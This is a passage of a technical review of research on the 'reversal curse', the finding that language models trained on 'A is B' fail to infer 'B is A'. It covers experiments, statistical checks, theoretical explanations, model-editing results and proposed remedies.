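The right-hand column gives the cleanest comparison because in both cells the model reads a description and has to supply a name. It nearly always succeeded when the training text put the description first and never did when the training text put the name first. The 50.0% in the other column is lower than 96.7% partly because reproducing a whole description word for word is harder than producing a name.

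Guessing at random among the 30 correct names would score 3.3%. A model would score zero if it answered every description with a name from the description-first sentences, because none of those names belongs to anyone in the name-first group. The model had learned from those sentences to produce those names after descriptions, and Berglund and colleagues observe that it did no better than a model that always answered this way.

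They then tried to fix the failure. They varied the training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and on the 7-billion-weight Llama-1, and reverse accuracy stayed near zero. They enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents, and the smallest GPT-3 got 99.9% on description-first facts in the forward direction and 0.0% in reverse. They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains only a few extra vectors at the start of the input. After prompt tuning on a single fact, Llama-1 gave the reversed answer no higher probability when prompted about the right person than when prompted about other people.

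The model scored 96.7% in the forward direction, and it can't have done so by reciting memorised sentences, because none of the test prompts appeared in the training text. It could complete new wordings as long as the description still came before the name. If storage were string-bound in the strictest sense, with a separate entry for each wording, the model should have failed on these prompts as well. The prompts did repeat the description more or less word for word, so a defender of string-bound storage could reasonably reply that the model stored only "this description, then this name" and ignored the words around it. On that view, though, the unit of storage is no longer the sentence.

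### The likelihood test

Training could raise the probability of the reversed answer and still leave the score at zero. At temperature zero, a name whose probability has risen from one in a million to one in a hundred still never appears, because some other token is more probable. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues gave the model the description from each of the 30 name-first facts in ten different prompts and averaged the log probability of the correct name across the ten. They did the same for a random wrong name and compared the two sets of 30 averages.

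In one run with the largest model, the mean was −10.47 for the correct names and −10.28 for the random ones. Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing probabilities, so

P(correct name | description) ÷ P(random name | description) = exp(−10.47 + 10.28) = exp(−0.19) ≈ 0.83

The correct name typically had a probability of about 28 in a million, and the random name about 34 in a million. A paired t-test gave p = 0.81, meaning that if the training had done nothing to connect the description with the right name, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 81% of the time.

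Berglund's team repeated the fine-tuning three times at each size, with different random starting points. The three runs of the largest model came out like this:

| Run (GPT-3, 175 billion weights) | Mean log-probability, correct name | Mean log-probability, random name | Ratio | p (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.47 | −10.28 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −19.49 | −18.79 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 3 | −10.87 | −11.15 | 1.32 | 0.62 |

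None of the twelve runs across the four model sizes showed a significant difference, either on the t-test or on a test that compares whole distributions instead of means.

With only 30 facts, the test could miss a fairly large effect. Working back from the p-value of 0.81, the first run in the table is compatible with the correct name being about four times as probable as a random one. This matters for partly linked storage, which predicts a small increase. But in eleven of the twelve runs the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one, and a real increase too small to detect would not shift the results in that direction. The runs share the same 30 facts, so they aren't twelve separate experiments. Even a fourfold increase would only raise the name's probability from about 30 in a million to about 120 in a million, whereas the model produces nearly every name correctly when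 it has learned the facts in the other order.

The test also answers the objection that some word orders are rarer than others, as they were in the footbridge example, because both names follow the same prompt. If a model gives lower probability to sentences that begin with a description, it penalises "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" and the same sentence with a wrong name to the same degree, so dividing one probability by the other cancels the penalty. The ratio then reflects how strongly the model connects this description with this person. Differences between the names, such as one being longer or more unusual, don't cancel within a single pair, but the random pairing should even them out over 30 facts.

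A ratio near 1 is therefore good evidence that the model's next-token probabilities did not reflect the reversed fact, but it is weaker evidence about the model's credence. The model had to produce the name after seeing only the description, which tests recall. None of the three experiments put both halves of a fact into a question, such as "Did Uriah Hawthorne compose 'Abyssal Melodies'?", and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Hofweber and colleagues' ratio of affirmations to denials requires those probabilities. So the likelihood test supports premise 3 if the premise is about answers to questions, but it doesn't show what credence any bridge principle would assign to the model.

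### Reversed instructions

In Experiment 3, Berglund's team replaced descriptions of people with instructions. They wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web", and used them in two datasets. Instructions in one dataset had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and those in the other had the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training text also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. The team then tested whether the model would follow the other 100 instructions when given the question.

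All three sizes of Llama-1 scored above 80% when the training instructions put the question first, and below 7% when they put the answer first. Seven per cent is more than a model would get by giving out the trained answers at random, but a model can beat random guessing by giving an answer of the right type, for example by answering any question about books with some book title from training. The answer-first dataset included a thousand cases in which an instruction in one order went with behaviour in the other order, but the models still didn't apply the pattern to the remaining hundred.

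The meaning of "is" can't explain this result, since both instructions ask for the same behaviour in ordinary English. But an instruction isn't true or false, so it doesn't express a proposition in which the model could have a credence. The experiment suggests that the order effect comes from how these models learn associations in general, whether or not the associations are beliefs about the world.

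### Celebrities and their parents

Experiment 2 involved no fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their mothers and fathers. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they asked GPT-4 to name a child of each of these parents, it succeeded 33% of the time.

These two figures became the paper's best-known result, but they are harder to interpret than the fine-tuning results. The 79% covers all the questions about parents, while the 33% covers only the parents that GPT-4 had already named. Because Berglund's team built the list for the reverse questions from GPT-4's successes, GPT-4's forward score on that list is 100% by construction, as they point out. Selecting on success exaggerates the gap, because the list includes any forward answers that GPT-4 got right by luck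 but does not select for lucky reverse answers. The list also favours facts that people usually write with the celebrity first. This second bias affects the results for GPT-3.5 and Llama-1, which the team tested on the same list but did not use to choose it.

The scoring, by contrast, favored the model. A parent may have several children, so the researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and counted it as answered if the celebrity's name came up at least once. A model that gave the right child only 4% of the time would pass about a third of such questions, since 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34. Their comparison of several models gives GPT-4 a score of 28% on the same questions, which seems to be the average over single tries. If so, most of its passes were not due to luck, and the generous rule added only about five points.

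Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. If the text often mentioned a parent before the child, a correct reverse answer is no evidence that the model can reverse a fact. Berglund's team suspect that such mentions are rare, but they describe their conclusions from this experiment as tentative. GPT-4 may also have been worse at naming the child because OpenAI had trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals, so the team also tested Llama-1 models that had no such training. All of these models were much better at naming the parent than the child, so caution about privacy can't be the whole explanation.

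The Tom Cruise example was a poor choice, as one of the researchers later agreed, because people refer to Cruise's mother by different names. Berglund and colleagues added a note to their announcement of the result saying that GPT-4 could sometimes answer the question with a different prompt. They expected more reliable failures for less famous actors who don't share a surname with the parent, since a shared surname reveals part of the answer. *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* explains how readers can test this. They first check that a chatbot can name such an actor's mother or father, then ask about the parent's child in a separate conversation that never mentions the actor's name. The separate conversation is needed because even GPT-3 reversed facts almost perfectly when they were in its prompt.

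A reader of that recipe also objected that the two questions are not equally hard even for a conventional database. Someone who asks about "Tom Cruise" almost certainly means the famous one. There may be many women called Mary Lee Pfeiffer, none of them famous, and a program would have to search all their children for a film star to find the right one. The objection is fair for Experiment 2 but does not apply to Experiment 1, where each description fits one person and each name is equally obscure.

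### Evidence from pretraining

Two other groups found the same asymmetry at about the same time with different methods. This makes it less likely that the curse is just a by-product of fine-tuning an already trained model on a few thousand short sentences, which is an artificial way to teach it facts.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated which training passages influenced a given output. An influence function approximates, without retraining the model, how much the probability of an output would change if the training text contained one more copy of a passage. One test case was the prompt "The first President of the United States was", completed with "George Washington". The most influential passages consistently contained a phrase like the one in the prompt, followed by the name. In the larger models this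 held even though the exact wording varied a good deal.

They then wrote passages of their own and measured the influence these would have had. According to the summary by Berglund and colleagues, passages in the reverse order had far less influence and seemed to help only by making the name more probable in general. The likelihood test measures the same difference, between a name that has become more probable after any prompt and one that has become more probable after the right prompt. The pattern also held for translation. For a prompt to translate an English sentence into Mandarin, passages with the Mandarin before the English had much less influence than passages with the English first.

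These results come from pretraining on real text, in models of up to 52 billion weights, which makes up for the main weakness of Experiment 1. But influence functions rely on a series of approximations, and outsiders can't check the results directly because the models are private. The results also show only which passages mattered for facts the model had learned, and don't include a case where a model had seen a fact in one order and failed to reverse it.

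Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on synthetic data, so they controlled everything in the training data. They report that the models "completely fail at inverse knowledge search", meaning that the models could not identify a person from facts about them when the training text had always given the person first. Their paper appeared a few days after Berglund's, and they also found signs of the failure in existing GPT models. Because their own models were trained only on synthetic text, their experiment leaves open the possibility that a model trained on more varied text would have learned to reverse facts. Berglund's experiment largely covers this gap, because GPT-3 had been trained on varied text before the team fine-tuned it, and it failed too.

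### Objections and replies

Most of the early criticism concerned the word "is". When the linguistics blog Language Log discussed the paper in September 2023, one commenter argued that the models were properly cautious, because "is" can also express membership of a group, as in "Socrates is a man". Another replied that the training sentences used the phrase "the composer of", which avoids this ambiguity, and that a model that reversed every sentence would reason as badly as one that reversed none.

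A version of the objection came up in the forum discussion of *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, the post presenting the results of Berglund's team. One participant checked his last ten tweets containing "A is B" and found ten different uses of "is", most of which could not be reversed. Another commenter made a similar point and concluded that a model may be right to be cautious until it has learned which sentences are reversible. One of the researchers answered that caution should lower the probability of the reversed sentence without removing it altogether, and that they had found no increase at all. This reply seems decisive to me for Experiment 1.

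A reader who thinks there is only a 10% chance that an "is" sentence can be reversed should still give Hawthorne a probability of about 0.1 when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies". GPT-3 typically gave such names a probability of about 0.00003.

Later researchers have tightened the definition in a way that avoids the objection. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes a fact as a relation R from A to B, and counts a model as successful only if it can recover A from B under the appropriate inverse relation. A test that only swaps A and B may check whether a model reverses sentences that it should not reverse.

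Berglund and colleagues also made their claims more modest. In the early abstract, posted in 2023, they called the result "a basic failure of logical deduction". The abstract of the version published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, leaves that phrase out and adds that models can deduce the reverse when the original sentence is in the prompt. It also replaces the opening example, "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany". A commenter on Language Log had pointed out that this is true only if one starts counting in 1949. Counting from 1871, the ninth chancellor was Friedrich Ebert.

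As an objection, a participant in the forum discussion described a post whose writer had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on an invented description of Tom Cruise. The writer found that the model could then produce the name from the description, but the same procedure failed with Uriah Hawthorne. One of the researchers replied that training on a single name may simply make the model say "Tom Cruise" more often, whatever the question. Ruling this out would require checking that the name had become more probable after the trained description than after other descriptions. Without that check, the result is weak evidence, though it raises the possibility that models reverse facts about familiar names more easily than facts about unfamiliar ones.

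Another participant asked why the curse matters. If people often ask a question in reverse, the answer will appear in the training text and the model will learn it, and if they never ask it, the failure does no harm. The researchers conceded much of this and thought the curse was probably not a big problem in practice, because many facts appear in both orders. But they replied that a model that helps with new scientific work needs recent or neglected facts, which few documents mention. The objection also doesn't affect premise 3. Facts that appear in only one order may be unimportant to most users, but only they can be used to test whether a model has learned more than the order it saw.

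### Newer models

The best retest on newer models is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested thirteen models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They did no fine-tuning, so their study resembles Experiment 2 more than Experiment 1. Each fact links two things, and the forward direction is the order in which the Wikipedia article mentions them. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The forward question is where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question is which band played its first gig there.

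Before comparing the two directions, they checked whether a model had stored the fact. They gave it the article up to the point where the second thing appears, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5 could answer forward questions for 82.9% of its stored facts and reverse questions for 74%. All thirteen models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions.

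When GPT-5 could write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, it gained 12 points on forward questions and 19 on reverse ones. This reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

The 9-point gap is far smaller than the one in Experiment 2, but this is weak evidence of progress, because Wikipedia facts are better known than the names of actors' parents and more of them probably appear in the training text in both orders. The study also has a milder form of a weakness in Experiment 2. Both checks for whether a model had stored a fact ran in the forward direction, so the comparison included only facts that the model could produce forwards when given plenty of help. Some of the 9 points may come from that selection.

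Calderon and colleagues also asked every question in two wordings, one close to the Wikipedia text and one more natural, and found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. In Experiment 1, GPT-3 likewise handled new phrasings but failed on the reverse order. If the models scored each string separately, rewording should hurt their performance too. The results fit better with a one-way link from one thing to another that many wordings can trigger.

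Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Experiment 1 on a model as recent as GPT-5. The closest work, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), reports training experiments on four reversal benchmarks. Models answered reverse questions only when their training had explicitly required them to predict the thing mentioned first in the original sentence. That agrees with the 2023 results, but it leaves open whether a much larger model, fine-tuned on sentences that always begin with "Uriah Hawthorne", would give his name even slightly more probability when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies".

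## Why next-token training stores a fact in one direction

Most explanations of the reversal curse begin with the training objective. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that ordinary next-token training on the text "A is B" raises P(B | A), the probability of B after A, but guarantees nothing about P(A | B). But models learn many things that no training example directly teaches them, so the objective alone doesn't explain why they don't also learn the reverse.

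### What the loss changes

Leaving out the word "is", the loss (the quantity that training reduces) on "A is B" has two terms:

loss = −log P(A) − log P(B | A)

Reducing −log P(A) makes A more probable at the start of a text, whatever comes next. This probably explains why reversed passages in Grosse and colleagues' study seemed to help only by making the name more probable in general. Reducing −log P(B | A) links A and B, but only from A to B.

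Applying Bayes' theorem to P(A) and P(B | A) gives the probability of A given B only for texts in which A comes first. It is the probability that A is the missing first word of a sentence ending in "is B". A question that mentions B first begins a different text, and a model can assign any probabilities to such texts without changing its loss on the texts it was trained on.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues follow the weights through training in a very small model, adapting a 2024 proof by Zhu and colleagues. The model is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, with only one layer. Transformers use attention, which gives each token in the context a weight for how much it contributes to a prediction. In this model, the score of a candidate token C is

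score(C) = Σ α(x) × Y(C, x), summing over the tokens x in the context

Here α(x) is the attention weight of x, and Y(C, x) is an entry in a table that records how strongly seeing x supports C. When the model has read A and the correct next token is B, a training step of size η changes the table as follows:

- Y(B, A) rises by η × α(A) × (1 − P(B)).
- Y(C, A) falls by η × α(A) × P(C), for every other token C.
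- Y(C, B) stays the same, for every C.

When the model predicts B, B is not yet in the context, so the loss doesn't depend on the column for B and training doesn't change that column. But the model needs it to answer a question that mentions B.

For example, suppose that the vocabulary has four tokens, every entry in the table starts at zero, and the attention weight and step size are both 1. Each token therefore starts with a probability of 0.25 after A. One step raises the probability of B after A to 0.475, a second raises it to 0.646, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The probability of A after B stays at 0.25 throughout. Berglund and colleagues' likelihood test had much the same result on a real model.

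The proof assumes that training can change each entry in the table independently. In a real network, the entries come from multiplying matrices that all tokens share, so a training step that links A to B could also alter the column for B. The proof therefore explains why the reverse link does not appear by default, but it does not show that a large network could never learn it.

Like GPT-3's success with new phrasings, this account fits poorly with strictly string-bound storage, because Y(B, A) contributes to every sentence in which A comes before the gap. Whether the account supports the retrieval limit depends on what counts as storing a fact. Someone who could inspect the whole table could find A by looking for the column in which B scores highest, just as one could find the owner of a phone number by reading an entire directory, but the model does no such search when it is given B.

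### Keys, values and edits

Larger models also have feed-forward layers, which process the vector at each position separately after attention has brought in information from other positions. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that these layers work as key-value memories, where the incoming vector acts as a key and the layer returns the value stored under it.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* uses this idea to describe how left-to-right models recall facts. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the layers collect information about the tower at the position of the word "Tower". The model can't use "located in" there, because those words come later. The key therefore depends only on the subject and the text before it, and the model selects the relevant attribute at the last position before the answer. A question about what stands in Paris uses Paris as the key, so the model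 looks up a different entry.

Model editing, which changes a fact in the weights without retraining the model, provides a test of this account. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It changes the matrix W that turns a key k into a value Wk. To make the same key return a new value z*, it sets

W(new) = W + (z* − Wk) k̂ᵀ

where k̂ is a vector scaled so that its product with k is 1. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly z*. For any other key, the output shifts by (z* − Wk) times that key's overlap with k̂. If a paraphrase has an overlap of 0.9, it gets nine-tenths of the change. If the key for a reverse question has an overlap of 0.01, the edit hardly affects it.

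Xu, Ma and colleagues built the BAKE benchmark in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) to test whether an edited fact also holds in reverse. For example, they edit a model to complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England" instead of "France", then ask for the capital of England. The edited model should answer "Paris". They tested nine editing methods on five models. On the 8-billion-weight LLaMA-3, AlphaEdit, which they describe as the state of the art, changed the answer 98.45% of the time in the direction of the edit but only 0.88% in reverse. A method that states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights alone reached 51.78% in reverse. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports that all editing algorithms share this weakness, and cites work on it from 2022, before the reversal curse had a name.

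This test is harder in one respect than Berglund and colleagues' experiment with invented people. Xu and colleagues kept only cases in which the model already knew the original reverse fact, so "Paris" had to become more probable than "London", an answer the model had learned from many texts. "Hawthorne" had no previously learned answer to compete with. But Xu and colleagues also found that most editing methods did not raise the probability of the new reverse answer above its level before editing, so competition from the old answer can't be the whole explanation.

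If one state served both directions, changing it should change both answers, so the editing results count against the retrieval-limit hypothesis. A defender could reply that the edit may have redirected the cue "Paris" to a different place without changing the stored fact about London and England. ROME's formula fits this reply, since ROME changes what one key returns. But the reply makes the hypothesis hard to test, because it would apply to any edit that changed only one answer.

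### The Identity Bridge theorem

The gradient explains why training doesn't strengthen the reverse link directly, but a network with shared weights might still acquire the link indirectly if a solution that included it were simpler. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that for a simple one-layer model, whether this happens depends on what else is in the training data.

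Their model reads two tokens, a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and predicts another name. Every name is a single token, and the model gives equal attention to both tokens:

scores = ½ × (column for the name) + ½ × (column for the relation)

The vector for "wife" is set to the negative of the vector for "husband", so the model starts with the information that the two relations are opposites. Any failure must therefore have another cause.

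Many tables would fit the training facts. Building on an earlier proof, Ma and colleagues show that gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, tends towards a particular one. Apart from its overall scale, this is the table with the smallest *nuclear norm* among those that give every correct answer a fixed lead over its rivals. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and roughly measures how many independent patterns the matrix contains and how strong they are.

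A simplified case with one couple shows how the argument works. Take the four entries that link Alice and Bob to each other and to themselves:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | p | x |
| Output: Bob | 1 | p |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires the bottom-left entry to be 1. The reverse fact needs x to be positive, but nothing in the training data requires that. If the model also trains on identity statements, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the entries marked p must be 1 as well. Otherwise they can stay at 0. The nuclear norm of this small table is 1 + x without identity statements and √(4 + (1 − x)²) with them, for x between 0 and 1:

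| Reverse entry x | Nuclear norm, forward fact only (p = 0) | Nuclear norm, with identity statements (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the training data contains only the forward fact, any reverse link increases the table's norm, so the table with the smallest norm has none. If the data also contains identity statements, the table with the smallest norm includes the reverse link, because that link makes all four entries equal, so they form a single pattern.

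Ma and colleagues prove both results for two or more couples. After training on forward facts only, every entry in the table from husbands to wives is zero. When asked for Bob's wife, the model gives Alice the same score as every other wife. The column for the relation still raises all the wives above all the husbands, so the model answers with a wife but has no information about which one is correct. When the training data includes identity statements, the correct wife scores higher than everyone else.

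The remedy works less well in a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama-3.2 with one billion weights on 100 couples, formed by pairing real first names at random. Accuracy on reverse questions stayed at 0% when the model trained on forward facts alone, and also when they added plain identity statements. In the second case the model learned a shortcut, which was to repeat the name in the question, and answered "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife about 60% of the time. They had more success with a rephrased version of the data:

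- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

This brought reverse accuracy to about 50%, with a similar result for parents and children. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but only about 10% when they were three tokens long. It also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, and was 55% at a weight decay of 0.30 but 12% at 0.15 and 33% at 0.45. This sensitivity would make the remedy hard to use in practice, and the theorem covers only single-token names.

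Ma and colleagues say they break the curse without reversed training data, which is true in the sense that no training sentence has "Alice" as the word to predict after a mention of Bob. But "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" trains the model to produce "Alice" as somebody's wife, and "Alice's husband" is another way of referring to Bob. The model learned that Alice's husband is named Bob and who the wife of "Alice's husband" is, and about half the time it transferred the second fact to "Bob". String-bound storage rules out such transfer between two expressions for one person, while partly linked storage predicts that it happens unreliably.

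### Training with both sides in view

A more direct remedy is to change the training objective. Lv and colleagues used GLM, a family of open models that can be trained either by ordinary next-token prediction or by filling in a hidden stretch of text with the words on both sides visible. They fine-tuned GLM both ways on Berglund and colleagues' invented people, with the name always before the description. They also devised a way to fine-tune Llama to fill gaps, although the finished model still processes text from left to right when answering.

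| Model | Fine-tuning objective | Forward: name given, description wanted | Reverse: description given, name wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-2B | Filling gaps | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-10B | Filling gaps | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama-7B | Next token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-7B | Filling gaps | 69.7% | 68.3% |

Both rows in each pair use the same model and the same facts, so the difference between them must come from the objective. Having to reproduce a whole description lowers the forward scores, as it did in Berglund and colleagues' own experiment.

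The remedy failed when Lv and colleagues trained models on text with the description before the name, then asked for the description given the name. Training models to fill gaps made the correct description more probable, but the models still hardly ever produced it. Lv and colleagues suspect that models learn in pretraining that a person fits many descriptions, which would make the one from fine-tuning hard to single out. Still, the increase in probability is the kind of weak link that Berglund and colleagues looked for after next-token training and didn't find.

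When A is hidden in "A is B", a model trained to fill gaps has to produce A from B. Jeon and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully explain why filling gaps helps with the reverse question, "B is ___". In the training example, "___ is B", the gap is to the left of B, while in the reverse question it is to the right. A model could learn to fill the first gap and still be unable to fill the second.

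Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer with the same kind of table as before. In both "___ is B" and "B is ___", B adds α × Y(A, B) to the score of A, where α is the attention from the gap to B. In most current models, the distance between two tokens affects α but not Y(A, B). Training on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B), and "B is ___" can use the same entry if its gap also gives enough attention to B. They prove that attention scores in the two orders should be positively correlated on average, under a statistical assumption that they call an idealisation and don't claim holds in real models.

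They tested the account on one-layer models, using sequences of a lowercase letter, its capital and some placeholders, with the lowercase letter always first in training. Models that filled gaps recovered the lowercase letter in the reversed order 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length. A left-to-right model scored above 99% forward and 0% in reverse. They then changed only how the gap-filling models represented position, using sequences of ten tokens. Reverse accuracy fell from 43.1% to 11.5% when position became part of the content that each token passes on, so that the entry for B depended on where B was. It rose to 99.8% with a method that adds only a fixed penalty for distance to the attention scores. This experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than the correlations are, because it changes the part of the model that is responsible according to the theory.

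Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned large models on facts in one direction. On T-REx, a set of facts that each link an entity to a description by a relation, the results were as follows:

| Model | How it generates text | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Fills gaps in any order (masked diffusion) | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B | Fills gaps in any order (masked diffusion) | 83.0% | 35.0% |
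| LLaMA-3.1 8B | Left to right | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | Left to right | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Dream started out as a left-to-right model, which may be why it did worse than LLaDA. The last row shows that the curse extends beyond the models of 2023 and affects a model designed for reasoning.

The theory explains how evidence that B goes with A can carry over to a new word order, but not how a model learns that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of", or how it avoids reversing sentences that it shouldn't. Even in a model trained to fill in hidden words, the forward and reverse answers come from different entries in the table, Y(B, A) and Y(A, B). Hiding different words of the same sentence trains each entry separately. Each entry serves more than one word order, which string-bound storage wouldn't allow, but nothing in the theory merges the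 two into one state for the proposition.

### Two entries after the fix

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry looked for such a merged state in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They compared a bidirectional model, which sees the words on both sides of a gap, with a decoder-only model, which reads from left to right. They trained the decoder-only model on each complete sentence preceded by a copy with some words hidden, and calculated the loss only on the complete sentence, so the model had to restore the hidden words while still predicting from left to right. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, so that the models could learn which relations can be reversed, but the facts used in the tests appeared in only one.

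| Benchmark | Bidirectional | Decoder-only, with masked copies | Either model, if the first-mentioned thing was never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal (arbitrary symbols) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities (such as "femp are more dangerous than glon") | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity (Berglund and colleagues' invented people) | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0% on these benchmarks. The gap between the two middle columns may be partly due to differences between the models, because the tests on nonsense entities and celebrities used BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, as the bidirectional model and Gemma-3, with 4 billion, as the decoder-only model.

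The last column supports the gradient explanation. In these runs, the models could see the whole sentence and had to restore other hidden words, but training never made them produce the thing mentioned first, which the paper calls the source. Seeing text on both sides was not enough by itself for them to learn the fact in reverse.

Another experiment suggests that the problem is more general than reversal. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a bidirectional model on facts of the form "A > B", where ">" stands for a relation. They sometimes hid A or the relation for the model to predict, but never B. When they then asked for B, in the same order as in training, the model scored 0%. It had seen B in every training step, but only as a clue to the other parts, so it had not learned to produce it. Coda-Forno and colleagues call this a *prediction bias*, and note that companies often fine-tune chatbots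 with the loss calculated only on the answers, which may have the same effect on information in the questions.

To find out whether the successful models had one entry per fact or two, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the vectors inside the feed-forward layers at the point where the model fills in the answer, using cosine distance averaged over 20 facts. In both kinds of model, the vector for a fact was far from the vector for its reverse. In the bidirectional model, the reverse was about as far away as an unrelated fact.

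Even if the vectors for a fact and its reverse are far apart, the step from one to the other might have a recognisable direction if the model had a general operation for reversing facts. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the vector for each reverse from the vector for the original, and did the same for pairs of facts that were not reversals. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart, with about 50% accuracy being chance. The probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts in the decoder-only model, and in the bidirectional model it mainly failed to distinguish them from pairs of facts about the same source. They conclude that both models appear to store the forward and reverse directions as separate entries.

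They add that the probe can detect only linear structure, so a nonlinear mapping between the two directions remains possible. Another problem is that they measured at the answer position, where one vector is about to produce B and the other A, so some distance is to be expected even if the model had used a shared representation of the fact earlier on. Comparing with unrelated facts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The two tests also give opposite results on which model groups facts more strongly by their source. It is the decoder-only model according to the distances and the bidirectional one according to the probe, so it would be unwise to rely on the finer details.

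The entries are more than crude associations between words, however. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the successful models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". They linked glon to femp only in sentences where the link made sense. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore allow that the bidirectional model may count as generalising in its behaviour, and that whether it uses one memory or two is a question about implementation.

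On these tests, the two directions don't look related inside the model. They should if the reversal curse is a retrieval limit, because masked training would then open a new route to a fact the model had already stored. The evidence better supports partly linked storage, because the models inferred held-out reversals from practice with other facts, which they couldn't do if the entries were completely separate. But these are small models, and nobody has run the same tests on a large model that learned a fact by ordinary next-token training. Large models also do as well on reverse questions as on forward ones when the questions are multiple-choice, according to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*.

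Editing experiments on LLaDA and Dream also point to two entries. These models largely escape the reversal curse, but changing a fact in both directions still means writing it twice. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* found that the key for a fact forms at whichever of the two entities is visible, and that it already includes the wording of the relation. In LLaDA, 84% of the effect of the first attention layer came from the connections that bring this wording in. An edit based on a single sentence therefore carried over unreliably to paraphrases and hardly at all to reverse questions. The paper's own editor installs a separate value for each direction, fitted to many partly hidden versions of the sentence. On Xu and colleagues' benchmark, it raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% for LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% for Dream. Editors built for left-to-right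 models raised it by less than three points.

The dependence on wording is the best evidence here that storage is tied to particular strings, but that dependence is limited. One shared value per direction was enough to cover many versions of the sentence, which suggests that similar wordings produce neighbouring keys rather than unconnected entries.

### The same concept as subject and as answer

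In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) argue that the curse comes from how transformers represent the things that facts are about. They consider this a deeper cause than the one in the gradient explanation, which makes the curse look like an inevitable result of next-token training. The binding problem, a long-standing topic in cognitive science, is how a brain or a network combines information spread across it into a single percept or piece of knowledge. A person who reads about the city that hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics, and later about the centre of the French Revolution, connects both to one concept of Paris. Wang and Sun suspect that transformers often fail to make this connection when a thing switches between being the subject of a sentence and being the answer the model has to predict.

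Wang and Sun tested this by removing names altogether. They represented each entity as a single learnable vector, and each fact as an entity, a relation and another entity. They trained ordinary transformers, with an ordinary left-to-right objective, on one group of entities in both directions, from which the models could learn the rule, and on another group in one direction only. They then tested the missing direction and measured *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking. A score of 1 means that the correct answer always came first. Models with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name and trained models to predict the names, reverse accuracy was 0.0%, whatever the architecture.

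This result is consistent with the proof that next-token training never updates the column for B, because the proof assumes that B has separate entries as an input and as an output, which training can change independently. In the abstract setting, each entity has one vector for both roles, so learning to produce Mary Stone as the answer to "Who is Tom Smith's wife?" can change the vector the model uses when a question begins with Mary Stone. The one-way loss helps explain the curse, but it causes the curse only in a model without a shared representation of the entity.

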